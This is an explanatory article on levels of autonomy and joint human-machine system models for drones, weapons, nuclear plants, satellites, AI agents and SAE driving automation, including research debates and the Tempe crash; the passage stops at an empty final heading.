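# Autonomy levels and joint human-machine models in weapons and vehicles

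## Two ways to describe an autonomous machine

Levels of autonomy are ordered categories for machines that can do some of their work without a person, such as self-driving cars, drones and guided weapons. At each higher level, the machine does more of the task. Engineers use these levels to plan designs, and regulators and armed forces use them, or similar but looser categories, to decide which rules apply to each machine. Since the early 1980s, a second group of researchers has argued for describing the joint system instead, which consists of the people, machines and procedures that together do a task. They treat this system as a single unit to be designed and tested.

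A manufacturer might use the label "level 4" to sell a drone that flies past a designated place and photographs it. A description of the same drone in use by a military unit would include the people involved. A planner draws the route and marks the areas the drone must avoid. A maintainer checks the camera and radio link and can ground the drone. An operator watches the flight from a ground station and can call the drone back. A commander chooses the target and is responsible for the result.

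The label is short and easy to apply across machines. A buyer can use it to compare two products, and a regulator can write one rule for every machine at level 4 or above. But the number means little without its scale. On the best-known scale, which has ten steps, a level 4 machine suggests one course of action and leaves the rest to a person. On the six-step scale for cars, a level 4 vehicle drives itself within set conditions, with nobody ready to take over. Even when everyone agrees on the scale, a designer cannot tell from the label whether the operator has five seconds or five minutes to call the drone back, whether she watches one aircraft or twelve, or who may change the route in flight. With the longer description, the designer can settle those questions, and a regulator can decide who needs training and who must be on duty. But it takes more work to write and goes out of date whenever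 the unit changes its staffing.

In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) compared American policies on weapons and vehicles. They think arguments over the word "autonomy" delay a more useful question, which is whether regulators should intervene in a system's design or in how people operate it. They distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override the machine, from indirect control, the trust that people can place in the machine's performance. An autonomy level reflects some aspects of direct control but almost nothing about indirect control, since a reliable drone and an unreliable one can have the same level.

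### What "autonomy" means

Automation means that a machine does work a person would otherwise do. Autonomy is harder to define. Firlej and Taeihagh report a common usage in which "automatic" means a simple mechanical response, "automated" means a more complex system that follows rules, and "autonomous" means a machine with some ability to learn. Many real machines fall between these categories.

*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) draws a sharper division between two senses of autonomy in everyday use. Self-sufficiency is the ability to do a task without outside help, as when a robot vacuum cleaner cleans a room alone. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control.

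A machine's ability to act by itself may not match the freedom people give it. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than the agency let them do. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) describes how NASA, worried about the cost of a failure, had a large team of engineers direct the rovers in detail, which the paper calls under-reliance. The opposite error is over-trust, where people leave a machine free to act in a situation beyond its abilities. An air unit could make either mistake with a drone. It could make the operator approve every turn of an aircraft that can find its own way, or it could let one with a poor obstacle sensor pick its own path through a city.

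Supervisory control lies between manual control and complete self-direction. A person sets goals and limits, watches a machine carry them out, and steps in when needed. The operator of an undersea robot arm, for example, might record a routine for taking a nut off a bolt, start it with one button, and take the control stick if the arm slips. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of supervisory jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

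### The ten-level scale

The ten steps come from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report that reviewed how people control distant submersibles and their manipulator arms. Engineers of the time could not build a robot to do such work alone, and Sheridan and Verplank offered levels of automation as a way to get part of the benefit while a person stayed in charge.

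If the photographing drone meets a storm, the computer at level 4 suggests one new route. At level 5 it flies that route if the operator approves. At level 6 it flies the route unless the operator refuses within a limited time. At level 10 it chooses and flies the route, ignoring the operator.

Each of these levels describes one decision. Johnson and colleagues point out that the title of the original 1978 table restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step", so the same drone could be at level 6 for its route and at level 1, where the person does everything, for the choice of target. The original table ran to three pages, with one column for the person's functions, another for the computer's, and arrows showing which functions depended on which. Most later authors reproduce a condensed version, a list of ten lines about the computer, which leaves out the operator's side of the work.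 Sheridan later expressed some surprise at how seriously readers had taken the published levels.

Johnson and colleagues use a slightly altered level 6 to show how much a machine's classification depends on what "autonomy" means. The machine is semi-autonomous by its number, six out of ten. It is fully autonomous in the sense of self-sufficiency, because it can do every part of the task work: find the options, select one and start the action. It has no autonomy in the sense of self-directedness, because a person initiates and directs everything it does.

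### A level for each stage

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single number with a separate level for each of four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The drone might rate high on acquisition because it points its own camera, high on analysis because its software marks likely vehicles in the pictures, low on decision because the commander chooses which vehicle deserves a second look, and high on action because it flies back there unaided. If instead a person studied the pictures and the software picked the next target, the drone could have the same average level but would need a very different ground station.

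Military writers similarly divide a machine's operation into a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and Firlej and Taeihagh note that its autonomy can differ at each stage. Autonomy can also differ across a weapon's functions. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers itself while a person does the targeting. Samsung's sentry gun finds targets with motion detectors but cannot move, navigate or fire on its own.

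Four stages are still a coarse description. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, a paper for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Miller (2005) called any framework of levels "a convenient parsing" of the countless ways people and automation can interact. He based his own scheme on how a supervisor delegates to a subordinate. The supervisor assigns a broad task ("overfly the target") or a narrow one ("fly to this waypoint"), and decides how much authority over the method and how many resources to give the subordinate. In Miller's example, the overflight breaks down into smaller tasks, each with its own degree of authority. The automation needs approval for its plan to get airborne, but has full authority over the flight to the target. For the photograph it may only recommend a course of action, and in the closing phase it acts freely but must report what it did.

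This description is very different from "level 4". It also describes a relationship, since every entry specifies what the supervisor keeps as well as what the machine gets. Miller arrived at it by refining the levels.

### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate about weapons, and to some extent about vehicles, uses three simpler categories. A person in the loop must approve each action before the machine takes it. A person on the loop can stop an action but need not approve it. A person out of the loop can neither approve nor stop actions while the machine runs. On the ten-step scale, the person is in the loop at level 5, on the loop at level 6, and out of the loop from level 7 upward, where the computer acts first and at most reports afterwards.

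Miller made the same distinctions but called them approval, override and full authority. He cautioned that override does not guarantee that the supervisor can intervene in time, or that her intervention will leave the system stable. These problems might rule out override for some systems.

Human approval can also be a weak check. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a statement by the American delegation to the international talks on autonomous weapons that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises little, if any, judgement. A system with a person in the loop can therefore involve less human thought than one with an attentive person on the loop. The three terms describe what a person is allowed to do, so a designer still has to find out what that person will manage to do when tired and monitoring several aircraft.

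Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, also speak of "out-of-the-loop" problems when an operator has lost track of what the machine is doing, even though her formal powers have not changed.

### The joint cognitive system

The rival view goes back to a 1983 paper by Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, *Cognitive systems engineering* (reprinted 1999), which defines a cognitive system as an adaptive system that uses knowledge about itself and its environment to plan and modify its actions. A person is a cognitive system, and some machines may be. Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), adds the single system that a person and a machine form together, and treats it as the thing to design and evaluate. *Engineering cognitive systems* (2017) reports that the field's founders meant its name to refer to the engineering of joint cognitive systems. People have misread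 it as systems engineering with some psychology added. In the founders' account, the operator has a model of the machine, and the machine has an image of the operator built into it, which the designer has to make fit the real person. The drone's alarm, for instance, may presuppose someone who is already looking at the screen.

Woods used an imaginary computer consultant to show what this changes. The machine runs the session, has the user fetch data, and produces a solution that is usually right, which the user accepts or rejects. The machine is a good product if judged by its accuracy, but Woods judged the machine and user as a pair and found the pair badly designed. The user is responsible for the outcome but has little practical authority, so they may reject everything the machine offers or stop judging and go along with it. They also get less of the practice they need to spot wrong answers.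 Woods thought a pair should outperform either part alone, but he expected this one to do no better than the machine alone, and perhaps worse.

This consultant is a level 4 machine on the ten-step scale, and so is one that lays out its evidence, lets the user test other explanations and flags the cases it handles badly.

### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides agree that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing them. Parasuraman and colleagues give this as their reason for choosing levels with care, and they present their model as an objective basis for that choice. Levels were also an advance because they gave designers more than two options. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) notes that earlier research had assigned each task to either the human or the machine, and it explores intermediate levels as a way to keep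 the operator involved.

Researchers disagree about whether further refinement can fix the scale. Johnson and colleagues argue that it cannot, because the four stages separate different kinds of work but still omit interdependence, the ways in which each party to a task needs, or can improve, what another party does. An operator who is supposed to stop the drone has to learn what it is about to do early enough to act, and no rating of the drone, on one axis or on four, shows whether she will. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, took a similar position in 2012 when it urged the department to abandon the debate over definitions of levels. This criticism is weaker against Miller's scheme, which already specifies who must inform whom and who must wait for approval, though it does not show a designer whether the operator will understand the information she receives.

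Automation specialists Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to fellow researcher Kaber, agree with him that the existing models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. That would be a serious flaw in a theory of human performance, but it matters less in a contract or a statute, where a scale is adequate if two readers put the same machine in the same class. The joint description needs a different test, which is to measure whether designers who work from it produce crews and machines that perform better together.

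## What is lost when autonomy is cut into levels

The human factors researcher David Kaber accepts that experiments on levels of automation have given inconsistent results. In a journal article, he called for finer-grained models and argued for keeping levels until someone found a better tool. Christopher Miller, who had designed the delegation scheme for the Air Force laboratory, objected in a 2017 reply that any set of levels has a built-in problem, however fine.

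### How the cutting goes wrong

People and machines can divide work in countless ways, and many of the differences are matters of degree. A supervisor can give a machine a slightly broader task, a little more money to spend, or a few more seconds before it acts. A scale divides this continuous, multidimensional space into a few levels. Miller calls this discretization and points out that it implies users of the scale can treat everything within a level as the same. In 2005 he defined a level as a label for a range of "relatively homogenous" relationships, but by 2017 he was offering a counterexample.

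Miller's example is an automated e-mail filter. A typical filter deletes some messages without telling the user, moves others to a junk folder, adds warnings to a few more, and delivers the rest. On the ten-step scale, the deletions are close to level 10. The junk folder is nearer level 8, where the computer reports what it did only if the user asks, and the warnings are just advice. No single level describes the whole filter, and a user who has lost an invoice needs to know which of these actions the filter took. Miller thinks the same distortion occurs even when a designer gives separate levels to the stages of each component.

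Two drone systems can also share a level and need very different things from their operators. At level 6, a drone acts unless the operator refuses in time. Suppose one operator watches a single drone that changes its route every twenty minutes and gives her a minute to refuse. Another watches twelve drones, each of which changes its route every four minutes and gives her ten seconds. If checking a route takes fifteen seconds, the first operator spends about 1% of her time on it and may have stopped paying attention by the time a bad route comes up. The second gets a new route every twenty seconds on average. Checking would fill three quarters of her time, and each drone would act before she had finished, so she could rarely stop a bad route. The first operator needs an alarm that gets her attention, while the second needs more time to refuse.

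A scale can also separate systems that are nearly alike. A drone that waits indefinitely for approval is at level 5, but the same drone is at level 6 if it treats an hour's silence as consent. The two versions work the same way for an operator who always answers within a minute.

The label works well enough as a rough description, but an air force that uses it to set one training course and one staffing ratio for every level 6 aircraft is treating the first operator's job and the second's as interchangeable.

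### Counting what a label leaves out

Suppose an engineer uses the four-stage model to rate a machine from one to ten at each stage. There are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 possible profiles. If all are equally likely, identifying one takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, which is a little more than thirteen yes-or-no questions. A label from a six-level scale carries at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, and reaches that maximum only if all six levels are equally common. Replacing the profile with a label therefore loses more than ten bits, and each label covers almost 1,700 profiles on average.

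Real machines fit some of the 10,000 profiles more often than others. Designers who let a machine choose its own actions usually let it gather its own information too, so a good label might let a reader guess much of the rest of the profile. But the profiles also leave out how long a drone waits and how many others its operator is watching, so the two drone systems above could have identical ratings at all four stages.

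Classifications leave out detail on purpose. Miller agrees that discretization can be very productive when it removes detail that hides an underlying explanation. But he argues that researchers do not yet know enough about how people and automation interact to say which details they can safely drop. He therefore wants researchers to first develop the better models that Kaber asked for, then derive an effective set of levels from them.

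### Levels that have no order

Levels are supposed to rank machines from less to more autonomy, but it is not always clear which of two machines has more. Miller's delegation scheme counts a broader task, more authority or more resources as more automation. He used the example of an assistant who books travel. One assistant can arrange a whole trip from the instruction to get the boss to Los Angeles on Monday, but must ask before each booking. Another books only flights, but never has to ask. The first has the broader task and the second has more authority. Anyone who ranks them has to decide how to weigh authority against breadth, and the facts about the two assistants don't determine the answer.

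This problem is common in the four-stage model. If "more automated" means at least as high at every stage, only about 18% of pairs of different profiles drawn at random from the 10,000 can be ranked. In the other 82%, one machine is higher at some stages and lower at others. A single numbered scale ranks these pairs anyway, using weights that its designers may never have written down.

### The other replies to Kaber

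According to Jamieson and Skraaning in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Kaber stays with levels because they are handy and because researchers have nothing better to offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model that predicts badly is not handy in safety-critical work, and that the lack of a replacement does not make it predict any better. They also doubt that finer levels would help. Since 1951, human factors researchers have been comparing what people and machines do well, and Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that the problem is the concepts rather than the amount of data.

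They had some support from practice. A working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration reported in 2013 that several airlines had first defined levels of cockpit automation as a simple hierarchy in their policies. The airlines then found that no such hierarchy existed, because pilots can select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer independently and in many combinations. They rewrote their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. Jamieson also attended a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, where a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful and nobody said yes. The airlines' experience is much better evidence than the workshop, because they had trained crews on a hierarchy and flown with it before giving it up.

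Levels can also lead designers to ask the wrong question. When Jamieson and Skraaning worked on plans for highly automated nuclear plants, they needed to know whether a crew should interact with many automated agents or with one that coordinates the rest, and whether one operator or the whole crew should do this. They found no useful guidance on either point in the research on levels.

Mica Endsley, who had studied intermediate levels with Kaber in the 1990s, defended the concept of levels, as did Christopher Wickens, who had developed the four-stage model with two others. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), Wickens argued that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. Part of his case rests on a testable prediction.

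### The lumberjack effect

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) describes the lumberjack effect, the prediction that more automation improves results while the machine works and makes them worse when it fails. ("DOA" is the degree of automation, which combines the stage and the level.) The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. One of the paper's examples is software that helps surgeons navigate inside a patient. A highly automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate, but its mistakes should have worse consequences than those of a simpler version.

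Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked the degrees of automation and ranked the results by which differences were statistically significant. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which can range from −1 to 1, and averaged it across experiments.

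| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people had to take over after a failure | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness (how well people knew what was going on) | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, although the one for workload narrowly missed statistical significance. The team also separately analysed six experiments in which the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, and found a correlation of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for taking over. They advised designers who worry about failures to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions. This is the most useful design advice from the research on levels,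 but only two of the six experiments measured how people took over, so the −0.90 is a weak basis for a general rule.

The meta-analysis also depended on being able to rank the machines in every experiment. The team acknowledged that they could not rank a machine with a high level at an early stage against one with a low level at a later stage. None of the 18 experiments included such a pair, but designers can easily have to choose between two such machines.

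Another weakness was the shortage of expert participants. Jamieson and Skraaning note that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that in one of those four, military volunteers did a task outside their expertise. The results from experts were mixed. In an experiment with air traffic controllers, the degree of automation had no effect on how they took over after a failure. Onnasch's team cite an experiment with airline pilots as support for the lumberjack effect, but they included only its result for routine performance in their averages. Wickens and colleagues later agreed that the lack of studies with real operators was a drawback.

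In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students controlled simulated air traffic. For half of them, the software moved aircraft out of each other's way by itself. For the other half, it only highlighted pairs on converging paths at the same height, and the student decided what to do. In both groups the software dealt correctly with 24 conflicts and missed six. As in earlier studies, the students who had only the highlighting resolved the missed conflicts faster. With either kind of software, students resolved fewer missed conflicts after their fatigue or workload had gone up. An air traffic manager would need to know about fatigue and workload, but no autonomy level includes them.

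### Tests in nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect in a more realistic setting, a full simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. Licensed crews followed realistic procedures with software that did varying amounts of the work. The crews' situation awareness rose as the software did more, the opposite of the prediction. The expected effects on workload, and on how crews handled failures, did not appear.

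Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test, because the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the software itself. In the experiment, a plant valve failed to close while the procedure software kept working, and more of that software might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. They also objected that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew how important each plant reading was. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it could have missed a real effect on how they handled failures. When the researchers asked the operators about being out of the loop, their ratings fitted the lumberjack effect.

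The point about the valve is the most damaging. Jamieson and Skraaning's study gives some evidence, from only eight crews, that crews with more automated procedures coped no worse with a fault in the plant, which a plant's designers would want to know. But it doesn't show how those crews would have managed if the software had skipped a step.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), presents this experiment alongside three others that they reanalysed. In an earlier trial of automated procedures at a French simulator, automation made routine work more efficient and had no effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. But most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they all worked alone and could ignore the software. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half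 power while operators stood by to help when something failed. The researchers found 17 probable cases where operators had lost track of the plant, and 127 where they had kept up. After examining the 17, they concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. But this study varied the displays, the staffing and the difficulty of the scenarios while keeping automation high throughout, so it had no condition with less automation for comparison.

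The remaining study tested the labels themselves. In 1998 two process experts and a nuclear engineer developed six realistic scenarios and classified each by its level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the classifications from technical records, which listed how many automatic controllers, protections and programs came into action in each scenario, how long each was active, and how often people took over from them. They tried many formulas, such as subtracting the manual work from the automatic work. The results differed from one formula to another and from the experts' classifications, and Jamieson and Skraaning could give a scenario almost any level by choosing among the formulas.

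They went too far in asking whether a level of automation is an abstraction with no root in reality, because a level partly describes who has the authority to decide, and a record of which devices were running does not show that. But the result is awkward for anyone who wants to use levels in a contract or statute, since it is not clear what two readers would look at in a complicated plant to agree on a level.

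### Why people keep writing scales

Many rules need a cut-off. A speed limit divides a continuous quantity into legal and illegal, though a car just under the limit differs little from one just over it. The limit works because speed has one dimension and officials can measure it. Autonomy has several dimensions, but a regulator still has to decide which machines need a licence, and a buyer has to say in a tender what the machine must do without help. A full description of each machine would not provide either cut-off. Researchers also benefit. Onnasch's team could combine experiments on aircraft, process control and other work because they could rank the machines within each experiment.

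Engineers still divide autonomy into levels even when they do not think it comes in steps. Baker and Phillips (2025), in *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels*, reviewed scales for cars, aircraft, surgical robots, factories, telecommunications networks and students. They describe autonomy as a continuous scale, but propose six levels for satellites to match the scales for cars and aircraft. They want to use the levels to explain satellites to lawmakers, officials and the public, and a coarse scale may be good enough for that. For now, the levels do not account for how complex the satellite, its surroundings and its mission are.

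Even so, one of their levels combines two relationships between operators and satellite. At level 3, a satellite can carry out its own plans for handling faults and risks without asking the ground, but it must submit its plans for the whole mission for approval. Its operators are out of the loop for some decisions and in the loop for others. This is clear from the description of level 3 but not from the number alone.

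In a follow-up paper, *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Baker and Phillips (2025) found that a scale for individual satellites left too much out, so they added a second for ground stations. They also criticised an older scale for drones, whose lower levels are for single aircraft and whose upper levels are for groups. It implies that every aircraft must reach about level 4 or 5 before it can join a group, even though some members may have simple jobs. They prefer to rate the group as a whole.

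*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) covers programs that use AI models to carry out tasks such as browsing the web or writing code. It names its five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to act without its user's involvement. The developer chooses how much autonomy an agent has, and can give a very capable agent little by making it consult the user before every action.

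Feng and colleagues demonstrate this with one agent, which keeps the same model, tools and research assignment at every level. At level 1 the user plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports when asked. At level 2 they share the work, and the user can edit the plan or take over any part of it. At level 3 the agent does the planning, and the user can pause it and ask for changes but may have no way to take control. These levels describe part of the supervisor's job, which the common ten-line version of the older scale mostly leaves out. Feng and colleagues also propose that an independent body issue certificates of an agent's autonomy, so that other developers know what to expect before they connect their software to it.

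On the scales for satellites and for AI agents, a system can be at a level that requires approval without a person giving it. Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI agent, so the user at the "approver" level may not be a person. A level 3 satellite sends its mission plans to the ground for approval. On Baker and Phillips's second scale, a highly automated ground station makes mission-level decisions and reports them to people afterwards. If such a station also handled the satellite's requests, both machines would have accurate labels, but no person would have approved the plan.

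### Which objections apply to every scale

Better design can answer several of the complaints. A scale can have separate levels for separate functions, as the airlines' experience suggests it should. It can describe the user's role and require the approver to be a person. A scale for single machines can leave out group size. Designers can also publish a test for each level so that two assessors reach the same answer. The most common scales lack some of these features, but using levels doesn't prevent a scale from having them.

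The evidence about the lumberjack effect bears on a different use of levels, which is to predict how people will perform. If the effect did not exist among experts, designers would lose a way of making that prediction, but a regulator could still use a level to decide which machines need a licence. Even if experts do show the effect, a level would not be a sufficient guide to safety. Slides published by NASA make the trade-off one of their main points, and add that transparency can reduce the harm when automation fails. Two machines with the same degree of automation can therefore be unequally dangerous, depending on how well their operators can see what the machines are doing.

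Any scale with a single number has to rank two systems even when each is more autonomous than the other in some respect, and has to treat different systems at the same level alike. Whether that does harm depends on the decision the scale is used for. A rule that every drone at level 6 or above must keep a record of its flights is reasonable, because the reason for keeping records is much the same for all of them. A rule that one operator may supervise twelve drones at level 6 is not, because the safe number depends on how often the drones need checking and how long they give the operator to refuse an action. A regulator could fix the second rule by, for instance, requiring at least a minute for refusal and limiting how many route changes reach one operator in an hour.

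## How the driving levels work and what they leave out

Carmakers, regulators and journalists usually describe automated cars with a six-step scale from SAE International, an association of engineers. The scale is part of J3016, whose latest edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). J3016 avoids some of the problems of other scales because it defines each level partly by what a person has to do and lets different functions of one car have different levels. But under J3016, nobody can establish a level by testing the car, which makes the levels awkward to use in law.

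SAE International published the first edition of its driving levels in 2014. It largely adopted levels that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute had published the year before, and added Level 5 at the top. SAE wrote the April 2021 edition with the International Organization for Standardization. The British catalogue entry, BSI's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), lists this edition as current but under review. DIN, the German standards body, has a project to revise it that began in August 2023, according to DIN's entry under the same title.

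### Five questions

J3016 divides up the dynamic driving task, which is the real-time work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching and responding. The task does not include choosing a destination or deciding when to leave. Anyone who knows how a feature is supposed to work can find its level by asking up to five questions in order.

1. Does the feature continuously steer or control speed, adjusting to the road and traffic? If it does neither, it is at Level 0.
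2. Does it do both at once? If it does only one, it is at Level 1.
3. Does it also do all the watching and responding? If the driver has to do some of this, it is at Level 2.
4. Does it provide its own fallback whenever it needs one? If it sometimes depends on a person, it is at Level 3.
5. Does it work only in certain conditions? If so, it is at Level 4. If not, it is at Level 5.

The fallback in the fourth question is what happens, and who must act, when the system fails or leaves its operational design domain. That domain is the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers designed it for. Suppose a Level 3 feature that drives in motorway traffic jams comes to a crash scene it cannot handle. It prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over, and she steers around the wreck. A Level 4 taxi with a serious fault turns on its hazard lights, pulls over, parks and calls for help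 by itself. SAE International calls a stable stop like this a minimal risk condition.

| Level | SAE International's name | Example | What the person in the car must do while the feature is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Automatic emergency braking | Drive |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car ahead | Steer, watch the road and correct the feature |
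| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steering and speed control together on a motorway | Watch the road and step in without waiting for a request |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Driving in motorway traffic jams | Take over on request, or when something on the car obviously breaks |
| 4 | High driving automation | A driverless taxi in one part of a city | Nothing |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Any trip that a typical driver could manage | Nothing |

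Some of the classifications are surprising. Ordinary cruise control is Level 0 because it holds a speed without reacting to the car ahead. Emergency braking is also Level 0 because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's job unchanged. A car can still be Level 5 if it pulls over in a blizzard that would also stop a human driver, or if its maker keeps it inside the United States for legal reasons.

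A level applies to a feature while it is in use, so one car can go through several levels in a single trip. A driver backs out of her garage at Level 0, then turns on adaptive cruise control, which is Level 1. On the motorway she adds automatic steering, which brings the car to Level 2. In a jam the car takes over completely at Level 3, and at the shops she gets out and sends it to find a parking space at Level 4. A law about "Level 3 cars" therefore has to specify whether it applies when the Level 3 feature is off.

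### The manufacturer's intention

SAE International states that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and that no complete set of tests could identify a feature's level. A Level 4 feature must reach a safe stop whenever it needs to, but a Level 3 feature may manage this most of the time, so a car that has stopped safely in a thousand trials could be at either level. Levels 2 and 3 can be even harder to tell apart from outside, because they differ in whether the driver must watch the road, which is required only at Level 2. SAE International says this division of roles depends on the car's design and the instructions the user receives.

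The manufacturer therefore assigns the level, using what it knows from design and testing. This means there can't be a published test for each level, as there could be for other scales. A regulator that relies only on the level is trusting the manufacturer's account of its own product, but it can still test for particular abilities that matter to it, such as whether the car stops when its driver does not respond.

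The level also stays the same when the car or the person fails to do what the design requires. A Level 5 feature does not drop to Level 4 because it meets one road it cannot handle. SAE International defines the "fallback-ready user" of a Level 3 car as someone able to drive and receptive to a request to take over, yet it still counts a person who has fallen asleep in the driver's seat as the fallback-ready user. This makes sense as a description of the role the designers assigned, but it means the level cannot show whether anyone in the car is able to take over.

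### The test car in Tempe

The difference between intention and use matters most during testing. In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing the car to drive without a person, but had put an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and step in if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that can set in when people monitor a machine that usually works.

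According to SAE International, a feature that its maker intends to be Level 4 when finished should not be classified as Level 2 merely because a test driver has to supervise it. By this rule, a car like Uber's has a high level throughout its development. But the operator in Tempe was doing a Level 2 driver's job, since she had to watch constantly and act without waiting for a request.

Critics of the levels object that a company can advertise a test car as Level 4 when it still depends on a person. The rule that allows this is sensible for engineers, who need a stable name for what they are building, but it is a poor basis for a permit to test on public roads. An official deciding on a permit needs to know what the person in the seat has to do now, for how long, and who checks that she is doing it.

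### When the driver does not answer

At Level 3, a driver may stop watching the road but must be able to notice a request to take over. SAE International compares this to hearing a fire alarm without having monitored it. The driver must also notice some faults without a request. If a front tyre bursts, she should feel the car pull to one side and take control, but she does not have to notice if the glass falls out of a side mirror.

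After a request, the feature continues to drive for at least several seconds and disengages after "an appropriate time". Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, and Thomas Sheridan, who had helped create the ten-step scale, published a critique of this arrangement in 2018, in which they asked what happens if the driver does not respond. Inagaki presented their analysis the same year in Japanese slides titled *何のための自動運転？ 誰のための自動運転？* ("Automated driving for what? Automated driving for whom?") (稲垣, 2018).

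He pointed out that a car at 120 km/h travels 333 metres in ten seconds. Within that distance, a driver who has been reading has to look up, work out what is happening and take control. He doubted that anyone could relax or concentrate on work while staying ready to do this at any moment. He also asked whether the driver would still have a legal duty to foresee and avoid a crash, and whether a court could find her negligent.

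Inagaki and Sheridan compared four kinds of request. They took one from J3016 and based the other three on steps of the ten-step scale, including a step that Inagaki adds between two of the original ten. The table lists the four kinds in the order they ranked them, from best to worst.

| Kind of request | What happens if the driver ignores it |
|---|---|
| The car asks her to take over and keeps driving until she does (level 5 on the ten-step scale) | The car brings itself to a safe stop |
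| The car asks her to take over within a set time, but lets her refuse (level 6) | The feature switches off and nobody is driving, though an explicit refusal would have led to a safe stop |
| The car asks her to take over within a set time (their reading of J3016) | The feature switches off and nobody is driving |
| The car tells her to take over at once, as the feature switches off ("level 6.5") | Nobody is driving |

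This is a good use of the ten-step scale, because whether to hand over control is a single decision.

Inagaki and Sheridan ranked the requests by assigning utilities to the outcomes, but simple algebra is enough to compare the first request with the third. Let *p* be the probability that the driver takes over in time. Let *S* be the value of a successful handover, *M* the value of a controlled stop, and *C* the value of a moving car that nobody controls. The request in J3016 is worth *pS* + (1 − *p*)*C* on average, and the request that waits for the driver is worth *pS* + (1 − *p*)*M*. The request that waits is better by (1 − *p*)(*M* − *C*), which is positive if the driver might not take over in time and a controlled stop is better than no control.

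The calculation assumes that drivers respond equally often to both requests. They might respond less often if they knew the car would stop by itself, which would reduce the advantage wherever a handover is better than a stop. But the car that stops by itself would still be the better choice unless a great many drivers became less responsive, because the other car is left uncontrolled at motorway speed when its driver doesn't respond.

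Inagaki concluded that Level 3 was not a goal worth pursuing. The best kind of request did not fit SAE International's 2016 definition of Level 3, because the car would no longer depend on the driver. He thought it did not fit the 2016 definition of Level 4 either, though it had fitted the 2014 one. He wanted SAE International to widen Level 3 or add a level above it.

### What changed in 2021

SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) describes a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4 as one of the main changes in the new edition. That edition gives the example of a motorway feature that alerts the person in the driver's seat as the motorway ends, and stops the car safely if they are asleep. The feature is Level 4, and the alert does not count as a request to intervene, because the car does not need a response.

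For Level 3, the new edition describes a "failure mitigation strategy", in which the car may come to a controlled stop in its lane and turn on its hazard lights if the driver fails to respond for a long time. This partly answers Inagaki and Sheridan, but it is optional. SAE International treats it as a function of the vehicle rather than of the driving system, and leaves it outside the scope of the levels. If a driver has a stroke, one Level 3 car may therefore stop while another keeps moving with nobody driving.

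A Level 4 car may also stop in its lane, if its makers judge that to be the safest available response. If the driver is asleep, a Level 3 car with the optional function and a Level 4 car could therefore do the same thing. They would still have different levels, because only the Level 4 car is designed to manage without the driver.

One argument for keeping Level 3 is that it lets makers accurately describe features that can reach the hard shoulder when there is one but cannot guarantee a safe stop everywhere. Regulators could still require every Level 3 car to be able to make a controlled stop in its lane, which is less demanding than guaranteeing a safe stop everywhere and would not require changing the scale. The stopped car would still obstruct the traffic behind it, so the driver's response would still matter.

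### How long drivers need

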